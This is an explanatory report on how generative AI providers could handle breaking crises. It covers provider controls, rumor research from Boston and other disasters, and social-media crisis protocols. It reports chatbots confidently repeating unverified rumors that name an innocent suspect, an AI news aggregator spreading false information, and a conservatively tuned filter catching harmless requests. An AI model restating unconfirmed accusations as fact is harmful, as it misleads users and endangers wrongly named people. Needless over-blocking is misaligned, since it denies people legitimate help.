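# How generative AI providers should respond to crises and breaking events

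## What an AI provider can change during a crisis

A crisis is a sudden event, such as an attack, a disaster or the outbreak of a war, in which people must act before the facts are known. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, now plays a part in those first hours. In the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. Providers, the companies that run generative AI as a service, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They must decide whether their products should behave differently during a crisis.

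An invented attack shows where the decisions fall.

- 17:10. A van drives into a crowd at a street market. Bystanders post shaky clips.
- 17:30. Two claims circulate online. One is that police have closed the central train station. The other is that the driver is a certain local man, whom a stranger has picked out from an old photograph.
- 17:50. Someone in another city asks an image generator for a picture of that man in handcuffs beside the van, and posts it.
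- 18:20. A website that uses AI to turn trending posts into news articles, and has no human editor, publishes the man's name. Automated accounts share the link thousands of times.
- 19:00. A woman whose brother works at the market asks a chatbot who did it. The chatbot searches the web, finds the article and gives her the name in a calm paragraph.
- 19:05. Her neighbor asks a different chatbot, which does not search. Its answer is that no such attack has taken place.
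- 21:30. Police confirm that the station is shut and that they are holding a suspect. They do not name him.
- 11:00 the next day. Police name the suspect, and he is someone else. Strangers have spent the night outside the first man's home.

Both claims at 17:30 were rumors, meaning that they were circulating but nobody had verified them. A rumor can turn out to be true, as the one about the station did, so a provider that suppressed every rumor would suppress some useful warnings. From 17:10 to 21:30 there was an information void, a period when many people are asking about an event but little reliable information exists. After a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport in 2024, a parliamentary inquiry found that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow", and days of anti-Muslim rioting followed. The quotation comes from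 *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), an article by a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

Stockwell distinguishes three uses of AI on such a day: making content, spreading it, and asking what happened. The picture at 17:50 is an example of the first. The website and the automated accounts are examples of the second, and both have real counterparts. An AI-driven news aggregator called Channel3Now was the first to publish the false information about the Southport suspect. After a car hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. When users ask a chatbot what happened, the model has nothing about the attack in its training data, so it has to rely on the web, which in an information void contains mostly guesses. The chatbot then restates a guess in confident, personal prose,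 and the user can no longer see how little evidence there was for it.

### Why retraining is too slow

The neighbor's chatbot failed for a different reason. A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and without a web search it has no record of anything later. Providers can't close this gap during a crisis by training a model on the news, because training, testing and releasing it takes too long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on capabilities and risks that accompanied the model, is dated 24 July, about eight weeks later. The gap grows for as long as the model stays in service. When reporters at Wired tested ChatGPT on breaking news in January 2026, the version they used had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why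 Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

Even if a provider could retrain its model overnight, it would be training on the first evening's rumors and would have to retrain after each police statement. In the first days, it has to work with the systems around the model instead.

### The controls

The times below are rough estimates from how each control works. They assume that someone with authority is awake.

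| Control | What it does | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions and facts before each conversation in the provider's app | Hours, or days with proper testing |
| Topic block | Makes the chatbot decline all questions on a subject | Hours |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Check a request before the model fulfils it, or the result before the user sees it, and then refuse, alter or redirect | Hours to adjust a filter, weeks to train a new one |
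| Search routing | Decides automatically whether the chatbot answers from memory or searches the web first | Hours to days |
| Live warning | Puts a notice beside an answer saying that the event is still unfolding and the answer may be wrong | Hours if the feature exists, weeks if not |
| Provenance mark | Shows, through a watermark or signed record, that AI made a file | Months to build, and useless for files made earlier |
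| Account ban | Cuts off a user who breaks the rules | Minutes, once someone has found the abuse |

A provider can use a system prompt to inform a model of events after its knowledge cutoff, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. On 12 June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Both events came after Opus 5's cutoff. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) therefore includes a short notice that gives the dates and instructs the model to confirm the events and, when it can search, to look for newer information. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes the notice in full on his blog, described its purpose as preventing incorrect answers about the suspension and restoration. For all other claims about events after May 2026, the prompt instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny what it cannot verify when it has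 no search.

Providers can also remove such notices later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it dropped a clarification about the Trump presidency because the new model's training data covered it, according to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Both cases were easy because the facts had settled, and in the export-control case Anthropic was directly involved. On the evening of an attack, a provider has no facts of its own, so it can add at most that something has happened and that nobody has confirmed who did it.

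A topic block is the bluntest of these tools. Ahead of the 2024 elections, Google restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that in tests early that year, Gemini consistently suggested a Google search instead. Those replies told voters little, but they contained no errors. A provider can impose such a restriction without telling anyone. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that in February 2026 Google's AI suddenly began giving only links for election queries in incognito mode. A study had found written summaries there in its previous round of tests.

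A filter can change an output instead of refusing the request. Since October 2026, OpenAI has returned cartoon-style illustrations when users ask for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). A drawing can still serve satire or comment, and viewers are less likely to mistake it for a photograph of a real event. The same treatment would have turned the handcuffs picture into a sketch. Filters can also reroute requests. Anthropic passes some requests from its Claude Fable 5 model to a less capable one, mainly to prevent misuse in areas like cybersecurity. But it has acknowledged that it tuned the system conservatively and that harmless requests sometimes trigger it, although it triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

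Chatbots do not search for every question because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. An automated search router guesses from a question's wording and context whether the model can answer from memory, and CJR notes that companies do not disclose how it works. The guess is hardest when it matters, because a question about sirens near a market does not obviously depend on something that happened an hour ago. A provider could force a search on any question about the affected city. This would have helped the neighbor but not the woman at 19:00, whose chatbot did search.

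Live warnings have a small precedent from the summer of 2024, when France called a snap election that fell outside the training data of Anthropic's model. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the company used the system prompt and a banner in the app to tell users more clearly about the cutoff.

Provenance marks and bans mostly help after the damage has begun. When PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined a fake picture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in US custody in January 2026, Google's Gemini detected the company's invisible watermark, SynthID, in uncropped copies. The check worked because Google had built the watermark long before it was needed. Bans cannot remove a picture that is already on thousands of phones, and Anthropic took only about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings.

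### Which changes reach which users

These controls all belong to the provider, which governs only part of the timeline. A platform is the service where people share what they have made, and its staff decide what a feed shows, labels or removes, so the bot accounts at 18:20 were for a platform to handle. Anthropic made this distinction in its 2024 account, arguing that chatbots carry a lower risk of amplification because they work mainly through one-to-one conversations. That is true of any single answer, but it is less reassuring when thousands of people ask the same chatbot the same question in one evening and get the same wrong name. Some companies are both provider and platform. Meta, for example, runs its chatbot, Meta AI, inside its own social apps.

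Developers of open-weight models have much less control. They publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. After that, they can't edit the system prompt on a user's machine or stop the user by closing an account. In 2024, when testers found wrong answers about voting from Meta's open-weight Llama 2, a Meta spokesman replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would use Meta AI, which mostly sent people to official sources. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta's guide for those developers did not refer to elections. If providers tighten their image generators after an attack, a determined forger can switch to a downloaded model, but casual users, who may account for much of the volume, probably won't.

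Changes that a provider makes to its own app do not always reach other companies' products that run on the same model. A consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude combines a model with a system prompt, a search tool, banners and filters. The API (application programming interface) sells access to the model to other companies, which build their own products around it and write their own instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page where the company publishes its app instructions, states that updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API". This separation is reasonable, since a law firm or a game studio would not want its product to change overnight because of an attack in another country. But a news app or a travel assistant that runs on the same model may keep denying the attack after the provider has fixed its own chatbot, and its users may not know whose model they are using.

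The gap also makes it harder to judge how well chatbots perform. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) put neutral questions about circulating claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models through their developer interfaces, just before it published its own articles. It counted 39 major errors in five months, some of them about the war with Iran. OpenAI objected that such tests do not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published its corrections, and several chatbots in the trial had improved once they could find those articles. We can therefore infer little from the retest about how the website would have answered in the first hours.

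Anthropic raised a similar objection in November 2026 to a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found that Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing went through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to the summary of NPR's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A few controls do apply to both the API and consumer apps. OpenAI, for instance, announced SynthID watermarks for images from both its API and ChatGPT.

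### Standing rules or event-specific safeguards

A provider could apply the same rules at all times, or it could add event-specific safeguards, which are rules or product changes it makes for one event and intends to remove afterward.

Standing rules work from the first minute, when the information void is greatest and nobody at the provider has heard about the van. They also mean the company doesn't have to decide which attacks and whose wars count as a crisis. A permanent rule against naming a suspect before the police do would have covered the 19:00 answer, and Anthropic's rule about unverifiable events would have covered the one at 19:05. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the company's automated classifiers and investigators as an "always-on first line of defense" that doesn't affect ordinary conversations. Rushed changes also bring errors. In February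 2024 Anthropic promised to point voters to a service with official information within weeks, and when Proof News found no sign of it, a spokesperson blamed "a couple of bugs".

One reason for event-specific safeguards is that a crisis changes what a request means. A realistic picture of a van in a market square is harmless on most days, but just after a van attack it can serve as false evidence. A provider that kept its crisis filters on all year would refuse novelists, filmmakers and teachers every day to prevent harm during a few hours. Permanent rules also miss cases. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterms. That is good for a scheduled election, but an unexpected attack may well produce more misses, and each would do more harm. Providers already make temporary changes for elections, and a Turing Institute report recommends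 prominent warnings on questions about unfolding events, as Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) reports.

Unlike an election, an attack has no date known in advance. A safeguard introduced too late misses the hours when it was needed, and one that nobody switches off could still be blocking true reports, like the one about the station, weeks later. The value of temporary rules depends a good deal on how quickly a provider can notice a crisis and whether it can be trusted to notice when the crisis ends.

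## How rumors spread after the Boston Marathon bombing and other disasters

A crisis safeguard has to last about as long as people wait for facts, and researchers were measuring that wait years before anyone could ask a chatbot about an attack. Their field, crisis informatics, studies how people use information technology in emergencies to find news, pass on warnings, organize help and, often, speculate. Much of its evidence on rumors comes from Twitter (now X) between 2010 and 2015, when outsiders could collect public posts in bulk.

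### Importance times ambiguity

The theory is older than the internet. In 1945 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman published a paper on wartime rumors, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They argued that rumors about a subject spread through a group in proportion to how important the subject is to its members and how ambiguous the evidence about it is. The usual shorthand is a formula:

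R ∼ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumor, i is importance and a is ambiguity. Because importance and ambiguity are multiplied, an ambiguous event that nobody cares about produces hardly any rumor, and neither does an important event whose facts are clear.

An attack raises both importance and ambiguity within minutes. The rule predicts the most rumors in the first hours and fewer as police and hospitals publish facts. It also predicts another wave whenever officials publish something important but incomplete, such as a photograph without a name. Nobody can make an attack less important to the people near it, so reducing rumors requires reducing ambiguity.

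Allport and Postman thought ambiguity could come from a lack of reliable news, from contradictory reports, or from distrust of whoever issues the news. Distrust proved hard to overcome in 1942. On 20 February they asked about 200 college students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% thought so. Three days later President Roosevelt devoted a broadcast to denying the rumors, and on 25 February they questioned a comparable group. A denial from the president was the most authoritative correction available, yet about 44% of the students who knew of the speech still believed the rumors, compared with about two-thirds of those who had missed it. The students had chosen whether to listen, so part of that difference may come from who tuned in.

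According to the reference publisher EBSCO, critics say the rule has little empirical support and leaves out emotion. The formula has no term for emotion, but Allport and Postman wrote about it at length. They argued that people pass on rumors partly to explain and relieve their own fear and anger. Of 1,000 rumors collected across the United States in 1942, 66% expressed hostility toward some group and 25% expressed fear.

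Researchers at the University of Washington still start from the rule. Their 2024 *American Scientist* article, "Rumors Have Rules", adds other conditions, such as how far people trust official information and whether they can contribute evidence of their own. They also explain why they returned to the word "rumor" after some years of talking about misinformation. Authorities lose credibility when they call a claim misinformation and later have to take it back, but they can respond to a rumor before anyone knows whether it is true. AI providers are in the same position on the first evening of a crisis, when many claims can't yet be confirmed or ruled out.

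### Three false rumors in Boston

Two bombs went off near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 14:49 on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring 264. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) examined whether Twitter users corrected one another afterward. The researchers collected tweets containing "boston", "bomb", "explosion", "marathon" or "blast" from 17:25 that day until 21 April. They gathered about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts, and 56% of the tweets were retweets.

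To find rumors, the team mapped the 100 most common hashtags and read the tweets around them. It chose three rumors that later proved false and used a keyword search to collect the tweets about each. Coders read every distinct tweet and marked it as misinformation if it supported the rumor, as a correction if it denied the rumor, and as "other" if it was unclear or off topic. They gave each copy the same mark as its original.

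| Rumor | Supporting tweets | Correcting tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the race | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44:1 |
| US government agents were behind the bombing | 3,793 | 212 | 18:1 |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5:1 |

The rumor about the girl grew out of an NBC News report at about 18:30 that an eight-year-old spectator had died. Forty-five minutes later, a Twitter user described the child as a girl who had been running the marathon, and within minutes another user added a picture of a girl in a race. Corrections peaked at roughly the same time as the rumor, but there were far fewer of them, and the rumor kept circulating at a low level after people had stopped correcting it.

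The "false flag" rumor began when users of sites such as Reddit and 4chan noticed, in photographs of the scene, two men in matching clothes with dark backpacks. Some thought an emblem on a cap meant the men were Navy SEALs, and others later decided they worked for private security firms. The rumor revived after police had killed one of the real suspects and caught the other. The people who corrected it mostly complained to one another about speculation and did not engage with those who believed it.

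On 18 April the FBI published grainy photographs of two unnamed suspects and asked the public to identify them. Within hours, several Twitter users remarked that one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student. Tripathi had been missing for a month and, it later emerged, had died weeks before the bombing. Until 02:00 the next morning, people tweeted about the resemblance one to three times a minute, mostly as a guess. Then some users claimed that the Boston police scanner had named him. Between 02:40 and 03:00 the number of tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690, and some established news outlets repeated the name. Corrections had begun to catch up by the time the FBI named the Tsarnaev brothers at about 06:40, and the rumor faded within a few hours.

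The ratios count tweets, so they are weak evidence of how many readers believed the rumors. They probably also understate how common corrections were, because a reply that said only "this is fake" contained none of the search words and was never collected. Collection started more than two and a half hours after the bombs exploded, took in no more than 50 tweets a second at busy times, and broke down several times.

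*Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the same tweets using finer categories that separated guesses and hedges from flat assertions. The study dropped two of its six original rumors because gaps in the data had removed more than half of the relevant tweets. One of the remaining rumors claimed that a woman had died just before her boyfriend could propose to her. Less than an hour after it appeared, users began attaching a real news photograph of a man comforting an injured woman, and tweets with the photograph made up most of the rumor's second burst. Today, users could generate an image to match such a rumor instead of having to find a photograph that happened to fit.

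### Why Chile and England looked better

Earlier work had been more encouraging. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013), in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, studied tweets from the days after Chile's magnitude-8.8 earthquake in February 2010. They compared seven false rumors with seven reports that reliable sources later confirmed. More than 95% of the tweets about the true reports affirmed them, while tweets about the false rumors were split about evenly between support and denial. This raised hopes that software could detect false rumors by looking for tweets that expressed doubt.

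The August 2011 riots in England gave a similar result, with a delay. *Reading the riots on Twitter* (Procter, Vis and Voss, 2013) drew on 2.6 million tweets and followed seven rumors in detail. One rumor, that rioters were attacking Birmingham Children's Hospital, was circulating by 19:03 UTC on 8 August. At 19:48 a user reported that his girlfriend had phoned her ward and found no sign of trouble. Five minutes later another pointed out that the hospital faces the city's central police station. Within two hours, denials outweighed claims. According to Poynter, the *Guardian*, which worked with the researchers, concluded that Twitter users often dispelled a rumor in two or three hours when the counter-evidence was strong. But latecomers could still revive a rumor by sharing an old tweet.

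The difference between 44:1 and 1:1 may come partly from how the tweets were counted. Castillo and colleagues set identical retweets aside before sorting tweets into categories, while the Boston ratios include every copy. The set for the running girl had 93,353 tweets but only 3,275 distinct ones, so a few popular tweets account for much of the 44:1 ratio.

The false-flag rumor allows a rough check, because people copied those tweets much less. Of its 4,525 tweets, 1,996 were distinct. Even if all 212 corrections and all 520 tweets marked "other" were distinct, that leaves 1,264 distinct tweets supporting the rumor, about six for each correction. Counting copies therefore can't explain the whole gap between supporting tweets and corrections.

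The results also depend on which rumors researchers choose. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media*, objected that earlier teams had all started from stories they already knew to be famous. With only three rumors from one city and seven from each of the other two events, one spectacular hoax can change the result a lot.

Another likely reason is that some rumors are easier to check than others. Anyone with a friend on the ward could check the hospital story, but no ordinary Twitter user could establish who had planted the Boston bombs, and investigators were still trying to find out. The audiences also differed. The Chilean researchers collected tweets from accounts in Santiago's time zone, plus others that used local keywords, so many of their users were living through the earthquake. The Boston dataset included anyone who tweeted the word "boston",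 and most of those 4.7 million accounts were presumably far from the city. People near an event have more reason to check a claim and more ways to do so, but during a big attack they are a small minority of those posting.

### How long a rumor stays open

For a larger study, *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga's team had journalists follow nine news events as they happened instead of starting from famous hoaxes. The events included the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris and the siege of a Sydney café. Afterward, the journalists read the most retweeted posts and picked out the rumors, whether true or false. A sample of 330 conversations contained 159 rumors that proved true, 68 that proved false and 103 that were never resolved. Where possible, the journalists also marked the tweet that resolved the rumor.

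The median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14 hours. It is easier to confirm that something happened than to show that it did not. The actual times were probably longer, because these medians include only the 129 rumors that had a tweet resolving them.

How long a rumor has gone unconfirmed is therefore a clue to whether it is true. Among the rumors that the journalists could judge, 70% proved true. Most of the true ones were confirmed within five hours, so a rumor still unconfirmed the next morning was more likely to be false than it had been the evening before. By then more people had repeated it, and the *American Scientist* article notes that repetition makes a claim easier to believe.

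Before a rumor was confirmed or debunked, users mostly supported it, whether or not it was true. Tweets supporting an unverified rumor drew by far the most retweets, mainly in the first few minutes, and denials drew the fewest at every stage. Accounts with many followers relative to the number they followed were also more likely to support a rumor than to challenge it. Nearly all the accounts with the highest ratios belonged to news organizations.

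*Rumor response, debunking response, and decision makings of misinformed Twitter users* (2018), a paper from the University at Buffalo, examines how individual users responded to four false rumors. Two were from the Boston bombing and two from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, including one that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. Depending on the rumor, 86 to 91% of the users who engaged with it spread it, 5 to 9% asked whether it was true, and 1 to 9% expressed doubt. After other users and the news media had debunked the rumors, 78 to 97% of those who had spread them neither deleted their tweets nor posted a clarification.

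The university's press release, *During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (Nealon, 2018), notes that the study left out people who read the tweets and ignored them, so the 86 to 91% is not a share of everyone who saw the rumor. Many people may have doubted the rumor without responding, and Twitter data would not show them.

### What official corrections achieve

A University of Washington team studied two cases in which an official account denied a false rumor. In one, Twitter users claimed that hijackers had seized a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet. Tweets denying the story eventually outnumbered those affirming it, and many of the denials were retweets of a handful of accounts, according to the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016). In the other, the Australian Federal Police stopped a rumor,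 GeekWire reported. Elodie Fichet, one of the researchers, concluded that official sources matter a great deal but limited the claim to the cases her team examined, TechRadar reported.

Her qualification is important. An airline knows where its planes are, so WestJet could settle the question as soon as it spoke. Likewise, once the FBI had identified the Tsarnaevs, its announcement ended the Tripathi rumor. But the false-flag rumor accused the government itself, so an official denial gave believers no new evidence. Allport and Postman's students had shown the same limit in 1942.

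Other evidence also favors official accounts, though most of it concerns natural disasters. *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing* (2020) found that during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, Twitter users engaged most with corrections from verified accounts, especially those of government organizations. In an article quoted in infoDOCKET's *How Rumors Spread on Social Media During Weather Disasters* (2018), the US National Science Foundation wrote that such accounts can stop rumors "especially when these agencies act quickly".

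Officials often respond too slowly. In Birmingham, more than 24 hours passed before a mainstream news organization tweeted a report from local police about the hospital. By then the public had settled the matter without them. After the hijacking scare, WestJet expanded its stock of pre-written tweets that staff could send without a manager's approval, so that it could respond officially before it had the full story. A provider could prepare its live warnings in the same way, since it can write "this event is still unfolding" without knowing any facts about the event.

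Officials can also be wrong. After the Chilean earthquake, Twitter users reported that a tsunami had hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. The authorities took no notice at first, but the tsunami turned out to be among the most devastating parts of the disaster. A chatbot that repeated only official statements would have left out that warning. For a physical danger like this, it would be safer to pass on the report, say plainly that it is unconfirmed, and advise people to move to high ground anyway. If the warning is false, people will have walked uphill unnecessarily. The chatbot should be much slower to repeat a rumor that names a murder suspect, because a false name can put an innocent person in danger.

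### What carries over to chatbots

All of these studies predate today's generative models, and all the recent ones measured public posts on one platform. X now sells the verification marks that once helped users pick out official accounts. The crowd may have changed too. In 2010, the hope of detecting rumors automatically rested on the idea that tweets expressing doubt came from people who had doubts, but inauthentic accounts can now supply much of the speculation, as they did after the Liverpool parade in 2025.

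Of these findings, the account of how rumors start probably applies best to chatbots. People still ask questions before anyone can answer them, and a chatbot that searches the web in the first hours will find what Twitter users found. The Boston and Zubiaga results suggest how a chatbot could go wrong. Counting the sources that support a claim doesn't help when support outnumbers correction by 18 to 1. Requiring evidence helps less than it should, because false rumors came with evidence about as often as true ones. In the median false rumor in Zubiaga's study, 89% of the tweets that took a position offered some evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation, before the rumor was resolved, compared with 85% for true rumors. Restricting searches to reputable outlets would exclude a site like Channel3Now, but not the newsrooms that repeated Tripathi's name. Grok, the chatbot inside X, has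 already repeated rumors during the Israel-Iran war and after the Bondi Beach attack.

An old laboratory experiment by Allport and Postman may be a better guide than the retweet counts to how chatbots distort a claim, because a retweet copies the claim exactly and a chatbot rewords it. One person heard a description of a picture and repeated it to a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, although the experimenters had asked for accuracy. People also changed the remaining details to fit their expectations. In more than half of the trials with one picture, a razor held by a white man was eventually described as being in a Black man's hand. If a chatbot summarizes an article that itself summarizes a post, words like "unconfirmed" may also drop out, but the experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

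The privacy of chatbot conversations also affects how errors get corrected. A false tweet can draw replies that other readers see, but nobody else sees a chatbot's answer, so people who know better can't contradict it. The provider usually has a record of the conversation, though, and could attach a correction to the earlier answer. Hardly any of the Twitter users who spread rumors corrected them for their own followers. The Twitter studies don't show whether people would read a provider's corrections.

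A direct test would ask several chatbots the same questions every hour from the start of a crisis and check each answer against what was known at that hour. Full Fact's 2026 trial came fairly close to this, and several chatbots in it gave better answers once they could find the charity's corrections. Corrections may therefore help chatbots more than they helped Twitter users, who seldom shared denials, because a chatbot may need to find only one good page. Until someone writes that page, the chatbot is working from the rumor, and for the median false rumor in Zubiaga's sample this took more than half a day.

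## Crisis protocols on social media platforms

Social media companies had to decide how to handle crises years before AI providers did, and most of their rules followed a particular event. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body that technology companies founded to keep terrorists from exploiting their services, responded with a joint procedure, which it describes in *Content Incident Protocol*. Twitter published *Introducing our crisis misinformation policy* in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Meta explains in *Crisis Policy Protocol* that it wrote its internal rules because the Oversight Board, a panel it set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended them. The EU included crisis powers in its Digital Services Act of 2022. The riots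 after the Southport murders led Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to draw up its *Crisis response protocol* (2026).

| Rules | Trigger | Who decides | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol, 2019–2025 | An attack that the perpetrator or an accomplice filmed, where the video shows murder or attempted murder and is spreading on members' platforms or seems bound to | GIFCT's Operating Board | Members share digital fingerprints of the video and exchange updates | Members confirm that the volume and likely impact have noticeably fallen |
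| Twitter's crisis misinformation policy, 2022 | A widespread threat to life, physical safety, health or basic subsistence | Twitter | Twitter stops recommending misleading posts, covers them with a warning and switches off likes and shares | Twitter named no end |
| Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol | A risk of imminent harm, on or off the platform | Meta | Meta picks from a set of measures, including temporary rules and extra support for fact-checkers | When Meta decides; Israel was still under it after 20 months |
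| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it | The European Commission, on a recommendation from national regulators | The largest platforms and search engines must assess their part in the threat, act on it and report | After three months at most, with one possible extension of up to three more |
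| Digital Services Act, Article 48 | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health | Companies and authorities, which agree a voluntary protocol in advance | Companies display official information, name a crisis contact and add resources | Each protocol must include a procedure for fixing its duration |
| Ofcom's crisis measures | An extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK, tied to a surge in illegal content or content harmful to children | Each platform, using its own indicators | The platform convenes a crisis team and, if large, opens a channel for the police | When the platform judges the crisis over; a written review follows |

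Most of these rules would not have covered the invented van attack at the street market. It would not have met GIFCT's conditions, because the driver filmed nothing. Twitter's policy required a "widespread" threat, which one van hardly poses, and it applied first to wars. Article 36 requires danger to a significant part of the EU. Ofcom's definition comes closest, because a local event can qualify if it seriously threatens public safety, for instance through riots. But Ofcom's measures concern terrorism, hate, harassment, stalking, threats, abuse and foreign interference, plus hateful, abusive or violent material that children may see, so they may not cover a calm post that names the wrong man as the attacker.

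### GIFCT's narrow trigger

GIFCT wrote the most exact trigger of the group. It required a real attack, footage by the attacker, a killing or attempted killing, and wide distribution, and no single company could start the protocol. Once the Operating Board declared it, members added hashes of the video to a shared database. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, so platforms can recognize copies without anyone watching them again.

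Most attacks did not meet the exact trigger for a full Content Incident Protocol. *Incident Response Activity* lists 27 GIFCT activations from Christchurch to August 2025, of which only nine after the Christchurch prototype were full protocols. GIFCT handled the Kabul attack of August 2021 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 under a looser category called "Incident".

In 2025 GIFCT retired all its old categories. A review had found widespread concern about AI-generated content around terrorist attacks, according to a summary of GIFCT's working-group report. Under GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*, members now respond in one of three ways. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage that the attacker produced. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attacks by someone with a significant online presence who produced no media during the attack. An Incident Advisory is deliberately flexible,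 for events where information is extremely unclear or that show no sign of ending.

Between 10 September 2025 and early October 2026, GIFCT activated the new framework 29 times, more activations than in the previous six and a half years. Fourteen of the 29 were advisories. The broader trigger probably accounts for much of the rise, though attacks may also have become more frequent. An unnecessary advisory does little harm, since GIFCT only circulates information and each member still acts under its own policies.

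### Twitter's policy and its end

Twitter's crisis protocol targeted false claims. Staff would call a claim misleading only after checking it against several credible public sources, such as conflict monitors, humanitarian organizations, open-source investigators and journalists. They would then stop recommending the post in timelines and search, and cover it with a notice that readers had to click through. Staff would prioritize accounts with wide reach, including state media and official government accounts. The protocol exempted strong commentary, fact-checks and first-person reports.

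Requiring several sources protected true reports but made the policy slow, because Twitter's staff depended on the same journalists and investigators as everyone else. The exemption for first-person accounts protected real witnesses, and presumably also people who falsely claimed to be witnesses.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 23 November the company stopped enforcing a separate rule against COVID-19 misinformation and disclosed this in a note on its website, as the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter says it has stopped policing COVID-19 misinformation under Musk* (2022) reported. It also dropped the crisis policy. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute on the internet and society, the policies of the company, now called X, no longer address false information that could harm people in wars, health emergencies or disasters. In 2026 X adopted a narrower rule on AI-made war videos.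 Twitter had never set conditions for ending the crisis policy, so its new management had none to meet before dropping it.

### Meta's protocol in two wars

Meta publishes little about its protocol. The Oversight Board asked it to put the protocol on its policy site, but Meta replied in *Violence in Ethiopia* that it would not add a separate page because the protocol guides the use of existing tools and "is not a policy per se". Elsewhere, Meta lists some of those tools, including limits on product features, caps on how many messages people can send, and reduced distribution of some content. The best evidence of how Meta uses them comes from two of the Board's rulings.

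In one case, on 15 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that posed as a news source shared an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings with its 161,000 followers. The video appeared under the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city that Iranian missiles were hitting around that time. The post drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems never ranked the reports high enough for human review. A classifier sent the video to outside fact-checkers on the first day, but Meta flags more material than they can review, and they never rated it.

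The protocol had been active for Israel since October 2023 and for Iran since the war began. But Meta told the Board that activating it had not changed its automated moderation, which ran on existing models and thresholds. Meta could automatically label only still images made with AI, and its in-house policy teams had to decide whether to apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label. Those teams reviewed the video after the Board had taken up the case and concluded that it was too late for a label to be worthwhile. According to *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta said it removes false claims only when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

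The Turing Institute commented on this case in November 2025. Its comment, *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), described how both sides used AI-generated images and video to exaggerate their military strength. In March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision, holding in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It cited the Turing comment on how quickly such material had spread. The Board did not think Meta should have removed the video, because misleading people is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression and the clip was unlikely to cause violence. Some members thought a label was too weak and wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts as well.

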